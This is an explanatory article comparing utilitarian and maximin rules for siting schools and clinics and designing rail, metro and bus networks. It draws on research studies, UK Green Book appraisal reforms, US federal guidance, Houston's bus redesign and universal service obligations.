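With three clinics, the p-center problem has a tie. Sites at 4, 10 and 20 also keep the longest distance to 4 km, although 6,000 people would have to travel that far instead of 3,000. With a fourth clinic, every town would have one and the two rules would agree.

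### School sites in Henan

Kong and colleagues solved both problems for real places in Henan Province, China. One was an urban area with 324 residential locations and 105 possible school sites, from which the planner could choose 12. They also tried weighted mixes of the average and the longest distance, like the mix of average and minimum utility described earlier.

| Rule | Average distance (km) | Longest distance (km) |
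|---|---|---|
| p-median | 0.398 | 1.071 |
| 90% average, 10% longest | 0.403 | 0.896 |
| 70% average, 30% longest | 0.422 | 0.832 |
| p-center | 0.448 | 0.779 |

Compared with the p-median sites, the p-center sites shorten the longest distance by 27 per cent and lengthen the average by 13 per cent. Giving the longest distance a weight of 10 per cent shortens it by 175 metres, about 60 per cent of the p-center reduction, and adds only 5 metres to the average instead of 50. In this town, a planner who cares about both measures has little reason to choose either pure rule.

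Maximin increased the average distance to school more in a rural area where people lived in clusters. With 22 schools, the average was 1.91 km at the p-median sites and 2.55 km at the p-center sites, a third longer, probably because moving a school towards a few distant homes takes it away from a whole cluster.

Kong and colleagues propose a different compromise, adding a penalty for each person who travels further than some threshold, such as the average distance. The penalty is proportional to the square of the excess. Across 17 test regions, some of them artificial, this rule raised the average distance by about 2.7 per cent and cut the standard deviation, a measure of how widely distances vary, by about 12 per cent. In the urban area with 12 schools, the rule gave a lower standard deviation than the p-center sites but did little to shorten the longest distance, which was still 1.006 km.

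The researchers reported that adding schools usually improved both efficiency and equality, which they measured by the standard deviation of distances. In the rural area, however, distances became less equal relative to their average when the number of schools rose from 22 to 30 under the p-median rule. The average distance fell by 16 per cent and the standard deviation by 10 per cent, but the Gini coefficient, which measures gaps relative to the average, rose from 0.407 to 0.441.

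### Three cities and a choice of exponent

A clinic mainly serves the people around it, but a railway line can shorten journeys between places far beyond its two ends. The effect of each rule is therefore harder to predict for railways than for clinics.

In He and colleagues' three-city example, the utilitarian rule selects the network with both lines from the large city, and maximin selects the one with a line between the two small cities. The power-sum rule shows how much extra weight on long journeys would change the decision.

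| Network | Sum of times | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines from the large city | 84 | 208 | 576 | 4 |
| One line between the small cities | 85 | 213 | 565 | 3 |

The first network is still better when the planner squares the times, but the second is better when the planner cubes them. Only five of the 37 travellers go between the small cities, so the exponent must be fairly large for their saving to outweigh the time that 16 others lose.

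These figures assume that buses take five times as long as trains. If they take only three times as long, the first network is also better at an exponent of 3, because faster buses make it less urgent to give everyone a railway.

### Railways in nine countries

He and colleagues applied the same model to Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They took the 20 largest urban areas in each country and estimated travel between them with the gravity formula. The cost of a line and the time to travel along it were proportional to its length, and journeys without a direct line took three times as long by bus or car. They then looked for the best network with exponents of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10, at budgets from one line to all possible lines.

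Larger exponents made travel times more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The differences between rules shrank as the budget grew, because a planner with a large budget can build most of the useful lines under any rule.

The researchers were puzzled to find that networks for exponents of 4 and above were almost always more equal than a network with every line built. They offer no clear explanation, but these networks may put trains on the long routes and leave short ones to slow buses, which would bring travel times closer together. Building the remaining lines would then speed up the journeys that were already short. If so, part of the extra equality comes from leaving those lines unbuilt, and a lower Gini coefficient is a poor reason to stop building.

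In France, with a small budget and an exponent of 1, the network was centred on Paris. As the exponent grew, the number of direct lines to Paris fell, and Clermont-Ferrand, a much smaller city near the middle of the country, became the hub. People could then cross from the north-west to the south-east, or from the north-east to the south-west, without going through Paris.

The long lines to Clermont-Ferrand left less money for short ones, so the more egalitarian plan left more cities without trains. Rouen, Grenoble and Saint-Étienne lost their railway connections, and their residents had to take a bus to Paris or Lyon first. This is acceptable under a rule based on journey times, because a slow bus to a nearby hub adds less time than a long detour across the country.

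The table gives journey lengths for people travelling to or from selected cities, averaged over travellers and over many budgets. Lengths are in the model's distance units, with distance travelled by bus multiplied by three.

| City | Exponent 1 | Exponent 4 | Exponent 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 409 | 416 | 432 |
| Rouen | 231 | 268 | 268 |
| Bordeaux | 601 | 579 | 606 |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 408 | 410 | 344 |
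| São Paulo | 343 | 387 | 443 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 613 | 752 | 893 |
| Manaus | 3,673 | 3,272 | 3,136 |

In Brazil, cities more than about 1,200 units from the others on average tended to do better with large exponents, and more central cities with small ones, as critics of each rule would expect. When the exponent rises from 1 to 10, Manaus, deep in the Amazon, gains 15 per cent, while the average journey becomes 29 per cent longer in São Paulo and 46 per cent longer in Rio.

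The French results are less straightforward. An exponent of 4 shortens the average journey by between 2 and 4 per cent for Bordeaux, Toulouse and Rennes, all far from the centre, and lengthens it by less than 2 per cent for Paris. But at an exponent of 10, the average is longer than at 1 for 17 of the 19 French cities in the published results, including Bordeaux, Toulouse and Nice. A large exponent gives priority to the longest journeys. Most people in a remote city make other journeys, which can become slower as a result. A planner who wants to help peripheral regions may therefore do better with a moderate exponent than one close to maximin.

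He and colleagues considered true maximin, which sets the exponent to infinity, too extreme for their main results. But the French figures suggest that even an exponent of 10 goes further than many planners would want.

### Serving every trip in Chattanooga

The railway study compares average journeys by city, whereas Pavia and colleagues compare groups of residents by their need for public transport. They used census data on commuting in Chattanooga and scored each neighbourhood's need by car ownership and household income. They divided trips into five groups by the score of the neighbourhood where each trip began.

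The study's baseline was the utilitarian network, which it treats as current practice because transit agencies usually try to maximise ridership. The maximin network lowered average utility from this baseline in all five groups, including the one with the greatest need.

This happens because maximin maximized the lowest utility among pairs of places rather than among groups of people. Suppose a group travels between ten pairs of places. A ridership network might give eight pairs a utility of 0.9 and leave two without service, for an average of 0.72. A maximin network has to serve all ten, so it might give each a utility of only 0.4. If every group travels between some well-served pairs and some unserved ones, maximin can lower every group's average while raising the lowest utility of any pair.

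If the planner had applied maximin to the five group averages instead, the ridership network would have ranked higher, because every group was better off under it. A transit agency that promises to help its poorest residents could therefore make them worse off on average by guaranteeing a connection between every pair of neighbourhoods. It might still choose the guarantee, because a higher average doesn't help someone who has no bus to work.

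The result changed when the planner took need into account. Let q be the need score, between 0 and 1, and u the utility of a pair. Pavia and colleagues maximised the smallest value of

(1 − q)u.

A high need score q makes this value small, so the planner has to raise the utility u to compensate. For example, a pair with a need score of 0.8 and a utility of 0.8 has the same value, 0.16, as a pair with a need score of 0.2 and a utility of 0.2. The first pair therefore needs four times the utility of the second for the two to count as equally badly off. With these weights, the neediest group could do better than under the ridership network, while the other groups would do worse.

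The benefit to the neediest was most noticeable at low budgets. When there was enough money to give every pair its shortest route, the choice of rule and the need scores made no difference. Pavia and colleagues think most cities are between these extremes. They suggest that a city that prefers to maximise ridership could offer travel vouchers or small on-demand vehicles to the areas left out, which would resemble a minimum level of service provided outside the main network.

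Utility in this model is relative to the route by car, so a two-kilometre detour on a four-kilometre trip counts as much as a ten-kilometre detour on a twenty-kilometre trip. The worst-served pair is the one with the largest detour in proportion to the length of its trip, which may not be the pair with the longest journey.

### Metro lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Where disadvantaged residents live affects how much a metro line built for them helps others. *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* examines this with a program that extends metro networks. The researchers divided Xi'an, in China, and Amsterdam into grids and sorted the squares into five groups by average house price. The program then planned a new line. One objective was to maximise the total travel demand that the line would satisfy, and another was to maximise the demand satisfied for the fifth of the city with the cheapest housing.

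Lines designed for the largest total did more for the groups with expensive housing in both cities, especially in Amsterdam, where expensive areas dominate the centre. In Xi'an, the line designed for the fifth with the cheapest housing also served other groups, because the five groups live relatively close together. The researchers call this a "trickle-up" effect. In Amsterdam, the equivalent line mainly benefited residents of the cheapest areas, which are concentrated in the south-east.

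Segregation can therefore increase the conflict between the two rules. In a mixed city, a line that connects poor neighbourhoods also passes through richer ones, so both benefit, whereas in a segregated city the planner has to choose whose part of town gets the line. However, the comparison covers only two cities, and their data differ. The researchers had movements from 25 million mobile phones in Xi'an, but had to estimate demand in Amsterdam from distance and how often people visit places.

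The paper calls the objective for the cheapest fifth Rawlsian, but it differs from maximin as defined here because the worst-off group is fixed in advance by house prices rather than by the quality of its transport. If a new line gave this group the best service in the city, the objective would still be to improve that group's service. Maximin applied to satisfied demand would instead prioritize whichever group then had the least demand satisfied. Fixing the group makes sense for a city that wants to use transport to help poorer areas, although average house prices don't identify poor tenants in expensive districts.

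The paper also reports how well the program did under each objective:

| Objective | What the score measures | Xi'an | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Demand satisfied for all groups | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Generalised Gini index | Demand with larger weights for worse-off groups | 8.13 | 2.53 |
| Cheapest fifth | Demand satisfied for that group only | 14.65 | 9.75 |

The scores show only how different computer programs perform on the same objective, so they can't be compared down a column. The score of 14.65 leaves out everyone outside the cheapest fifth who uses the line, and the Gini score is a weighted sum on another scale. The scores therefore don't show that Xi'an would lose three-quarters of its benefits by helping the cheapest fifth. To calculate how much benefit is lost by choosing a fairer line, a planner would need the total demand that each line satisfies.

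### When one improvement serves both rules

Bullinger and colleagues study a planner who improves an existing network instead of designing a new one. The planner can upgrade a fixed number of links, and each upgrade multiplies a link's travel time by a fraction α. If α is 0.5, a ten-minute link takes five minutes after the upgrade.

In their example with two travellers, one upgrade was best under both rules because both travellers could reroute over the same link. Shared links like this resemble Xi'an's mixed neighbourhoods in that a planner who finds one does not have to choose between improving the total and helping the worst-off.

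Finding such links is difficult because upgrades that are useless separately can be valuable together. Suppose eleven travellers each have a direct route of eleven links that take about a minute each. A shared motorway also has eleven one-minute links, but getting on and getting off take an extra minute each, so nobody uses it. The planner can upgrade ten links, cutting the travel time on each to a tenth.

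A natural method is a greedy algorithm, which chooses the upgrade that helps most at each step. The first upgrade on the motorway would cut the motorway route from 13 minutes to 12.1, which is still slower than the direct routes, so it would help nobody. An upgrade on a direct route would save one traveller about 0.9 minutes. The greedy planner therefore spends the whole budget on ten separate direct routes.

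| Plan | Total travel time (minutes) | Longest journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy upgrades on direct routes | about 112 | about 11 |
| Ten upgrades on the motorway | 44 | 4 |

The motorway plan is far better under both rules, but its benefits begin only with the third upgrade. The opposite method, which starts with every link upgraded and repeatedly drops the least useful one, also fails. When every link is upgraded, the direct routes are slightly quicker than the motorway, so the planner drops the motorway links first.

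Bullinger and colleagues prove that neither greedy method can guarantee a better result than doing nothing. Upgrading every link would reduce travel times only to a fraction α of their original values, so the original times are at most 1/α times the best possible.

### Why the best network is hard to compute

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 links to upgrade out of 100, so checking every plan is impractical. Bullinger and colleagues found an algorithm that avoids checking most plans when there is only one traveller. It extends a standard shortest-route method by recording the quickest way to reach each place with no upgrades, with one, with two and so on.

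The problem is also manageable for two travellers. Their best routes never need to share more than one continuous stretch, so they consist of at most five separate pieces of road, and the algorithm finds the best way to divide the upgrades among those pieces. With more travellers, the number of ways routes can join and separate grows quickly. The researchers show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

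The problem is easier when everyone travels to the same place, such as a hospital. The routes then fit together like the branches of a tree. The computation still roughly triples with each additional traveller, but it grows much more slowly with the size of the network.

With no limit on the number of travellers, the problem is NP-complete under both rules, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and nobody knows whether it is true. He and colleagues prove that designing a railway network is also NP-complete for every positive whole-number exponent and for maximin.

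A planner might settle for a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best, but for maximin even this is hard. Bullinger and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a longest journey within a factor smaller than

(α + 1)/(2α)

of the best possible. The table compares this limit with the guarantee from doing nothing.

| Travel time after an upgrade, as a fraction of the original (α) | No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below | Factor guaranteed by doing nothing |
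|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 10 |

The case of α = 0.5, where an upgrade halves a link's travel time, shows where the limit comes from. Suppose twelve villages must each reach a city through a junction, and every link takes an hour before upgrades. The planner can upgrade 15 links, enough for one link from each village and three links from junctions to the city. If three junctions together connect to all twelve villages, every journey can use two upgraded links and take one hour. Otherwise, at least one village must use a link that hasn't been upgraded, and its journey takes at least an hour and a half.

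If three suitable junctions existed, an algorithm that guaranteed a factor below 1.5 would always find a plan with journeys shorter than an hour and a half. Its answer would therefore show whether they existed. That question is an example of the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm with this guarantee would prove that P = NP.

The argument does not work for the utilitarian rule. If a thousand villages could each have a one-hour journey, the total would be 1,000 hours, and adding half an hour to one village's journey would raise it only to 1,000.5. An algorithm could therefore miss the best plan and still come within 0.05% of the best total. This doesn't prove that the sum is easy to approximate. Bullinger and colleagues leave that question open for α above 0. When upgrades reduce travel time to nothing (α = 0), they show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result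 within any fixed factor of the best under either rule. They also cite a result that the total is very hard to approximate in a related problem where people can travel only on the links the planner builds.

These results describe the worst cases, and researchers often do much better in practice. For 13 French cities, the largest number for which the exact answer could be computed, a search program by He and colleagues produced networks with a total travel time about 1 per cent above the minimum. Pavia and colleagues solved their Chattanooga model almost exactly on a powerful computer. In the metro study, however, the simple program's line for the cheapest fifth met 11 per cent less of that group's demand than a deep-learning program's line in Xi'an, and 16 per cent less in Amsterdam.

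An authority may therefore be unable to prove that it has done all it can for the worst-off. Comparing two plans is much easier, since a computer can quickly work out every journey under each. Residents who think they have found a better plan can propose it, and the authority can check whether it is better.

### What the models leave out

All four network studies hold travel demand fixed, even though the number of travellers on a route depends partly on which network the planner chooses.

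Land use would change too. If Clermont-Ferrand became the centre of the French railways, employers and residents might move there over the following decades. Under the gravity formula, doubling its population would double the demand for travel between it and every other city, which would make the hub more valuable to a utilitarian planner. The same process would strengthen Paris if the lines converged there. A metro line through cheap neighbourhoods could also raise rents and push out the tenants it was meant to serve, so different people would live in the cheapest fifth of the city.

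The models simplify journeys. He and colleagues ignore the time people lose when they change trains, which makes any hub look better than it is. Pavia and colleagues leave out the frequency of service, so their results omit the shorter waits that busy routes can justify. The models also simplify construction costs. The railway budget limits the total length of track, which favours short lines, whereas in Bullinger and colleagues' model every upgrade costs the same whatever its length. The second assumption suits express bus routes better than tunnels.

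Existing networks may be the most important omission for a government that wants to use these results. Pavia and colleagues and He and colleagues both start with an empty map, but most cities and countries already have lines that they will not tear up. French planners, for example, have to decide which line to add to a network centred on Paris, and the best addition need not be a line to Clermont-Ferrand. He and colleagues propose measuring real networks with different exponents to find where each lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes.

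The metro study and the upgrading model do start with something already built, but they plan all the improvements at once. Governments usually approve a few projects a year. If they choose the most useful project each time, they are following the greedy method, and could spend decades improving separate roads without ever starting the motorway. A planner can avoid this by choosing the whole network first and then the order of construction, but the early stages may bring little benefit to anyone.

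## How governments and transit agencies choose

Few governments adopt the utilitarian rule or maximin by name. Officials usually use cost-benefit analysis to compare projects, and ministers or elected boards then decide how far to depart from the result. The law also guarantees everyone a minimum level of some services.

### Adding up benefits in money

Cost-benefit analysis is the utilitarian rule with money in place of utility. Analysts also discount the future, so that a pound of benefit next year counts for slightly less than a pound today. British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance, which is mandatory for central departments that propose significant spending. Two of its summary measures are:

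- Net present social value = present value of benefits − present value of costs
- Benefit-cost ratio (BCR) = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs

Suppose each person-minute in the hospital example, repeated over the life of the road, has a present value of £900, and each road costs £9 million. The city's road (project A) is then worth £24.3 million and has a BCR of 2.7. The suburb's road (B) has a BCR of 1.8, and the village's road (C) has a BCR of 0.3. A government with money for many small projects could fund them in order of BCR, highest first, until the money ran out. This would get close to the largest total benefit its budget could buy, and the village's road would be near the bottom of the list.

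High land values can also help a project, because developers can afford to contribute most where they can sell homes for much more than they cost to build. The Green Book has a separate measure for the return on public money, which subtracts private contributions from both the benefits and the costs. If a housebuilder paid £3 million towards the suburb's road, the road's BCR would still be 1.8, but the return on public money would be (16.2 − 3)/6, or 2.2.

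HM Treasury tells analysts to assume, in general, that anyone who takes a job created by a project leaves another job elsewhere in the country. Departments can set this assumption aside only with compelling evidence and their chief economist's approval. Under the assumption, a road that brings 200 jobs to a depressed town adds nothing to national employment. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might still value moving those jobs to the town.

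### The complaint about London and the South East

Local leaders outside London and the South East have long complained that the Green Book steers money towards those regions. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reports their argument that benefit-cost ratios are higher there because populations are denser and land is more expensive. A 2020 review found no bias in the method, but concluded that the way officials applied it was likely to undermine the government's aim of "levelling up" poorer regions.

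HM Treasury's 2025 review similarly found no conclusive evidence that the method favours certain regions, or that BCRs are systematically higher in London and the South East. It also rejected the claim that richer travellers' time counts for more. The Department for Transport recommends the same value of time across the country, £16 an hour for commuting and £7 for leisure, although values for business trips vary by mode and distance. The Treasury also rejected the claim that expensive land inflates the benefits of building on it, arguing that analysts count the increase in the land's value when its use changes, which can be small where the land is already valuable and costly to develop.

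These replies do not change the effect of density. Project A is worth nine times as much as project C even though everyone's minutes have the same value. Even if they agreed on every figure, a utilitarian would call this an accurate count of the benefits, while someone who follows maximin would call it a fault that biases the method.

The finding on BCRs is also weaker than it sounds, because HM Treasury admitted that poor transparency made it difficult to show that BCRs were not biased, or that any bias had not skewed decisions. The government responded by requiring departments to publish business cases for major projects within four months of Treasury approval. A year later, five departments had published 14 between them, and some had published none of those they should have, according to HM Treasury's progress report, *Green Book Review 2025* (2026). Even if every department complied,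 the published cases would not be enough to check for regional bias, because that would also require the business cases for projects that were not approved.

### BCRs in the 2026 Green Book

The February 2026 edition tells officials not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is below a set value, such as 2. It adds that a proposal with a BCR below 1 may still be value for money if it has significant benefits that analysts cannot express in pounds, though it should still face rigorous scrutiny.

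In the hospital example, a threshold of 2 would have ruled out both the suburb's road and the village's. Officials can now recommend the village road, but they have to explain what it offers besides time savings. HM Treasury suggests calculating how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth for a project to break even. For the village road (project C), the answer is £6.3 million, or £63,000 per villager. Ministers would have to decide whether quicker emergency care and less isolation were worth that much. To prefer C to A on total value, they would have to value those benefits at £216,000 per villager.

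Another instruction, which may matter more, is that officials should use BCRs only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. An option that does not meet the objective cannot be value for money, whatever its BCR. If the objective is to reduce the region's total travel time to hospital, project A is the best option. If it is to bring everyone within an hour of the hospital, only project C qualifies, and officials discard A before calculating its BCR. The second objective sets a floor for everyone, and officials then use the sum of benefits only to find the best way of reaching it.

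Ministers can therefore choose between the two rules before the analysis starts, when they set the objective. The Green Book leaves that decision to them, which is reasonable in a democracy, but it means that removing BCR thresholds doesn't guarantee remote places anything. A minister who cares mainly about total growth can set objectives that favour cities and still comply fully with the new guidance.

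### How far income weights go

The Green Book also allows analysts to count benefits to poorer people more heavily. The weight for a group is

(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

with household incomes adjusted for the number of people they support. The exponent 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra money falls as people become richer. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted results as well.

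The table applies the formula to the hospital example. It assumes that a minute has the same value for everyone and that the city's median income equals the nation's, so project A stays at 27,000 weighted person-minutes.

| Place's median income, as a share of the national median | Weight | Project B, if this is the suburb | Project C, if this is the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
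| 75% | 1.45 | 26,200 | 4,400 |
| 50% | 2.46 | 44,300 | 7,400 |
| 25% | 6.06 | 109,100 | 18,200 |
| 18% | 9.29 | 167,300 | 27,900 |

The suburb's road ranks above the city's when the suburb's median income is below about 73 per cent of the national figure, which is low but plausible. The village's road ranks above the city's only when the village's median income is below about 18 per cent of the national figure. The usual British poverty line is 60 per cent of the median, and a village whose typical household was on that line would have a weight of only 1.94. The exponent would have to be about 3.2 for the road of a village at half the national median to rank above the city's.

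Income weights are therefore very different from maximin. They can change the ranking of projects that serve two fairly large groups, but they will seldom justify a project that helps only a hundred people. If the villagers were retirees with twice the median income, their weight would be only 0.41, and the road would rank even lower.

Even 7,400 may be too high. A uniform value of time already puts a higher value on poorer travellers' time than many of them would pay, so adding an income weight can adjust for their poverty twice. If willingness to pay for time is proportional to income, villagers on half the median income would value a minute at half the standard rate. Applying the income weight of 2.46 gives 1.23 times the standard rate, so project C is worth about 3,700 instead of 7,400.

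During the 2025 review, many of those consulted asked for clearer instructions on using weights. The published formula provides some, but ministers can still decide how much influence to give the weighted figures.

### Business cases for a whole place

HM Treasury also accepted a criticism of business cases, the documents officials prepare to justify spending. Officials usually use them to decide how best to carry out a particular project, and rarely to decide which projects a struggling area needs. A new station may attract few passengers without new housing, and the housing may not sell without a station, so each looks like a poor investment when assessed alone, as the motorway did to the greedy planner who never started it.

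The Treasury has responded with place-based business cases, which assess transport, housing, skills and other projects in one area together. It is testing them in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth. In east Birmingham, for example, the plan combines health, housing and skills. All four pilots are in urban areas, so they may reveal little about places like the village.

In June 2026, HM Treasury promised to publish guidance on these business cases in the autumn. On 22 October, it announced in *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) that the reforms would come with the Budget the following week. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for changes to the Green Book as mayor of Greater Manchester. The update log on HM Treasury's page for *The Green Book* (2013) has an entry for 28 October, but it covers only discounting. The place-based guidance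 may still have appeared, since the Treasury often publishes supplementary guidance separately.

The discounting change lowered the main rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years' time is worth about £356,000 today at the old rate and about £412,000 at the new one. The change favours long-lived projects such as railways over those that pay off quickly. It does not specifically help remote places, because a tunnel lasts as long in London as in Cumbria.

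Opinions of the reforms differ partly by region. HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing* quotes a supporter from the Liverpool City Region who calls the new edition "a massive step towards fairness". Transport East, a regional transport body, thinks it could bring fairer investment to rural and coastal communities. The MJ's *Spending review Green Book reforms revealed* quotes Jonathan Werran of the think tank Localis, who warned that the changes would favour particular parts of the country over the places where returns are easiest to secure, which he thought could be bad news for London and the South East. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said the reforms would ensure that no region had Treasury guidance "wielded against them".

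Werran's objection has some merit if the new approach leads ministers to fund projects with smaller total benefits. It has less if projects that looked weak when assessed separately turn out to be worth more together, because a utilitarian would also want to find those projects.

Other critics doubt that better guidance will change much. *Place Based Business Cases* (Riley, 2026) argues that business cases often become a compliance exercise for winning competitive funding and rely too much on consultants. The Treasury also wants each project judged by its contribution to the local plan instead of by comparison with projects elsewhere. That works for choosing projects within Plymouth, but it leaves unclear how the government will divide the national budget between places such as Plymouth and Port Talbot.

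A place also needs staff who can make its case. Pugh surveyed 88 officers from 57 strategic authorities for *Place-based Business Case and Economic Appraisal*. Sixty-two per cent said their organisation had little or no dedicated expertise in appraisal, and more than three-quarters had never held the Green Book qualification. When central government awards money by competition, a remote district can lose because it could not afford to prepare a good bid. HM Treasury acknowledges that bidding costs deter some authorities and offers direct allocation as an alternative.

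Some of these decisions will soon move out of London. Under HM Treasury's *The Fiscal Devolution Roadmap* (2026), English mayors will receive part of the income tax paid in their areas from April 2028 and can invest it in infrastructure. A share of income tax raises more per person where incomes are high, so the effect on poorer regions depends on the promised mechanisms to stop any area from falling too far behind. Each mayor will also have to choose between cities and villages within their own area.

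### The United States

American federal guidance briefly moved closer to Britain's. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The new version allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income and suggested an exponent of 1.4. That exponent would give a village at half the median income a weight of 2.64 and raise project C to about 7,900, still far below the city's 27,000.

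The objection to such weights is that they can justify wasteful transfers. With a weight of 2.64, a programme that took $2 from a household on the median income to give $1 to a household on half that income would pass the test. The tax system could probably move the same money with less waste, as Harberger argued about roads and parks. But leaving out the weights is also a value judgement, because it counts a dollar the same for rich and poor households.

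On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003. Under the reinstated circular, agencies describe separately who gains and who loses, but it does not provide for income weights in the total. British analysts can therefore present a weighted total for which American analysts have no official formula.

Circular A-4 covers regulations, so it does not directly determine which towns get roads. Congress distributes much of the federal money for highways and transit by formula, and the Department of Transportation awards some of the rest through competitive grants. In January 2025 the department issued an order calling for cost-benefit analysis in its grant decisions and for preference, where the law allows, to communities with marriage and birth rates above the national average. Neither the utilitarian rule nor maximin supports that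 preference, and it conflicts with anonymity because it favours certain kinds of community regardless of how well transport serves them.

### Ridership or coverage

Transit agencies choose between dense and remote places every time they redraw a bus map. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker, author of *Human Transit* (2011), describes this as a choice between ridership and coverage. An agency that wants ridership concentrates frequent buses where many people live and work close together. An agency that wants coverage spreads its buses so that as many people as possible have some service nearby, even if few use it.

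Suppose an agency has 20 buses to run on four busy routes and a dozen outlying ones. A round trip on any route takes an hour, so each bus provides one departure an hour.

| Share of buses for ridership | Interval on the four busy routes | Outlying routes with an hourly bus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 60% | 20 minutes | 8 |

Raising the busy routes' share of service from 60 to 80 per cent cuts their average wait from 10 minutes to 7.5, but four outlying routes lose their only bus. Walker argues that no technical analysis can determine the right share, because both goals are legitimate and they conflict. He wants elected officials to choose a percentage openly and let planners design the best network for each part. Otherwise people will criticise the agency for running empty buses on outlying routes, and then for neglecting the outskirts when it cuts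 those routes.

Ridership is close to the utilitarian sum, although it counts trips rather than the benefit of each trip. Coverage is closer to a floor than to maximin, because the agency does not have to keep improving the worst-served place. Unlike a pure floor rule, fixing a percentage limits the cost of the floor in advance, but the money may run out before everyone is covered. In the example, even the 60 per cent split leaves four of the 12 outlying routes without a bus.

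### Houston's new bus network

Houston is the best-known test of this approach. Its transit agency, METRO, had been spending somewhat more than half of its bus budget on services designed to attract high ridership, and its board decided to raise that share to about 80 per cent. Walker was one of the consultants. On 16 August 2015 the agency replaced almost the whole local network at once. Many of the old routes led downtown. The new network was more of a grid, with buses on the main routes at least every 15 minutes, including at weekends.

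METRO reported that boardings on local buses and trains rose by about 7 per cent, or some 4.5 million, over roughly the first year. The increase is encouraging because the agency achieved it largely by rearranging existing service, but it overstates the redesign's effect on ridership. Two light rail lines had opened in May 2015 and attracted new passengers. A grid also makes more people change vehicles, and each change counts as another boarding.

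Total boardings are an even poorer measure of what people lost in the change. If someone lost a nearby bus and stopped travelling, the total would fall by only a few boardings a week, which a busy route can replace in minutes. To judge the redesign by maximin, METRO would have had to find the people with the worst service before and after and compare how far they could travel. Houston is therefore reasonable evidence that concentrating service can raise ridership, but it does not show whether an 80 per cent share was fair to everyone else.

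### Universal service as a legal floor

Laws sometimes take part of this decision away from planners. A universal service obligation requires a provider to offer a basic service to everyone in its territory, usually at an affordable or uniform price. Royal Mail, for example, must deliver letters anywhere in the United Kingdom at a uniform price. A letter to an island costs more to deliver than one across town, so people who send local letters help pay for deliveries to remote places.

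Households can insist on a minimum service such as postal delivery, and a village without its post can take the matter to a regulator. If a village falls below a minister's target, it can only complain. Regulators can still lower the minimum, as the British regulator Ofcom did when people sent fewer letters. It allowed Royal Mail to deliver second-class post only every other weekday from July 2025.

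Some obligations also limit spending per household. Under the British broadband obligation, introduced in 2020, a home without a decent connection can request one with a download speed of at least 10 megabits per second. The provider pays up to £3,400 per home, and the household pays the rest. If a line to a farmhouse costs £10,000, the farmer owes £6,600. The limit prevents one remote house from using up money that could connect many others, but it leaves out the people for whom the guarantee matters most. The hospital road, at £90,000 per villager, would far exceed any such limit.

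In the United States, telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service in rural areas and elsewhere. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 aims to give rural customers services and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. This standard is more ambitious than a fixed minimum because it rises as city service improves.

Guarantees of this kind are less common for buses. English councils must consider local transport needs, but no general law entitles every village to a bus. In 2021 the countryside charity CPRE estimated that an hourly service to every village in England, from early morning to midnight, would cost £2.7 billion a year. A government unwilling to spend that much could guarantee less, such as a few buses a day or a bookable minibus. Most villagers would probably prefer a modest service they could count on to an hourly one that was never funded.
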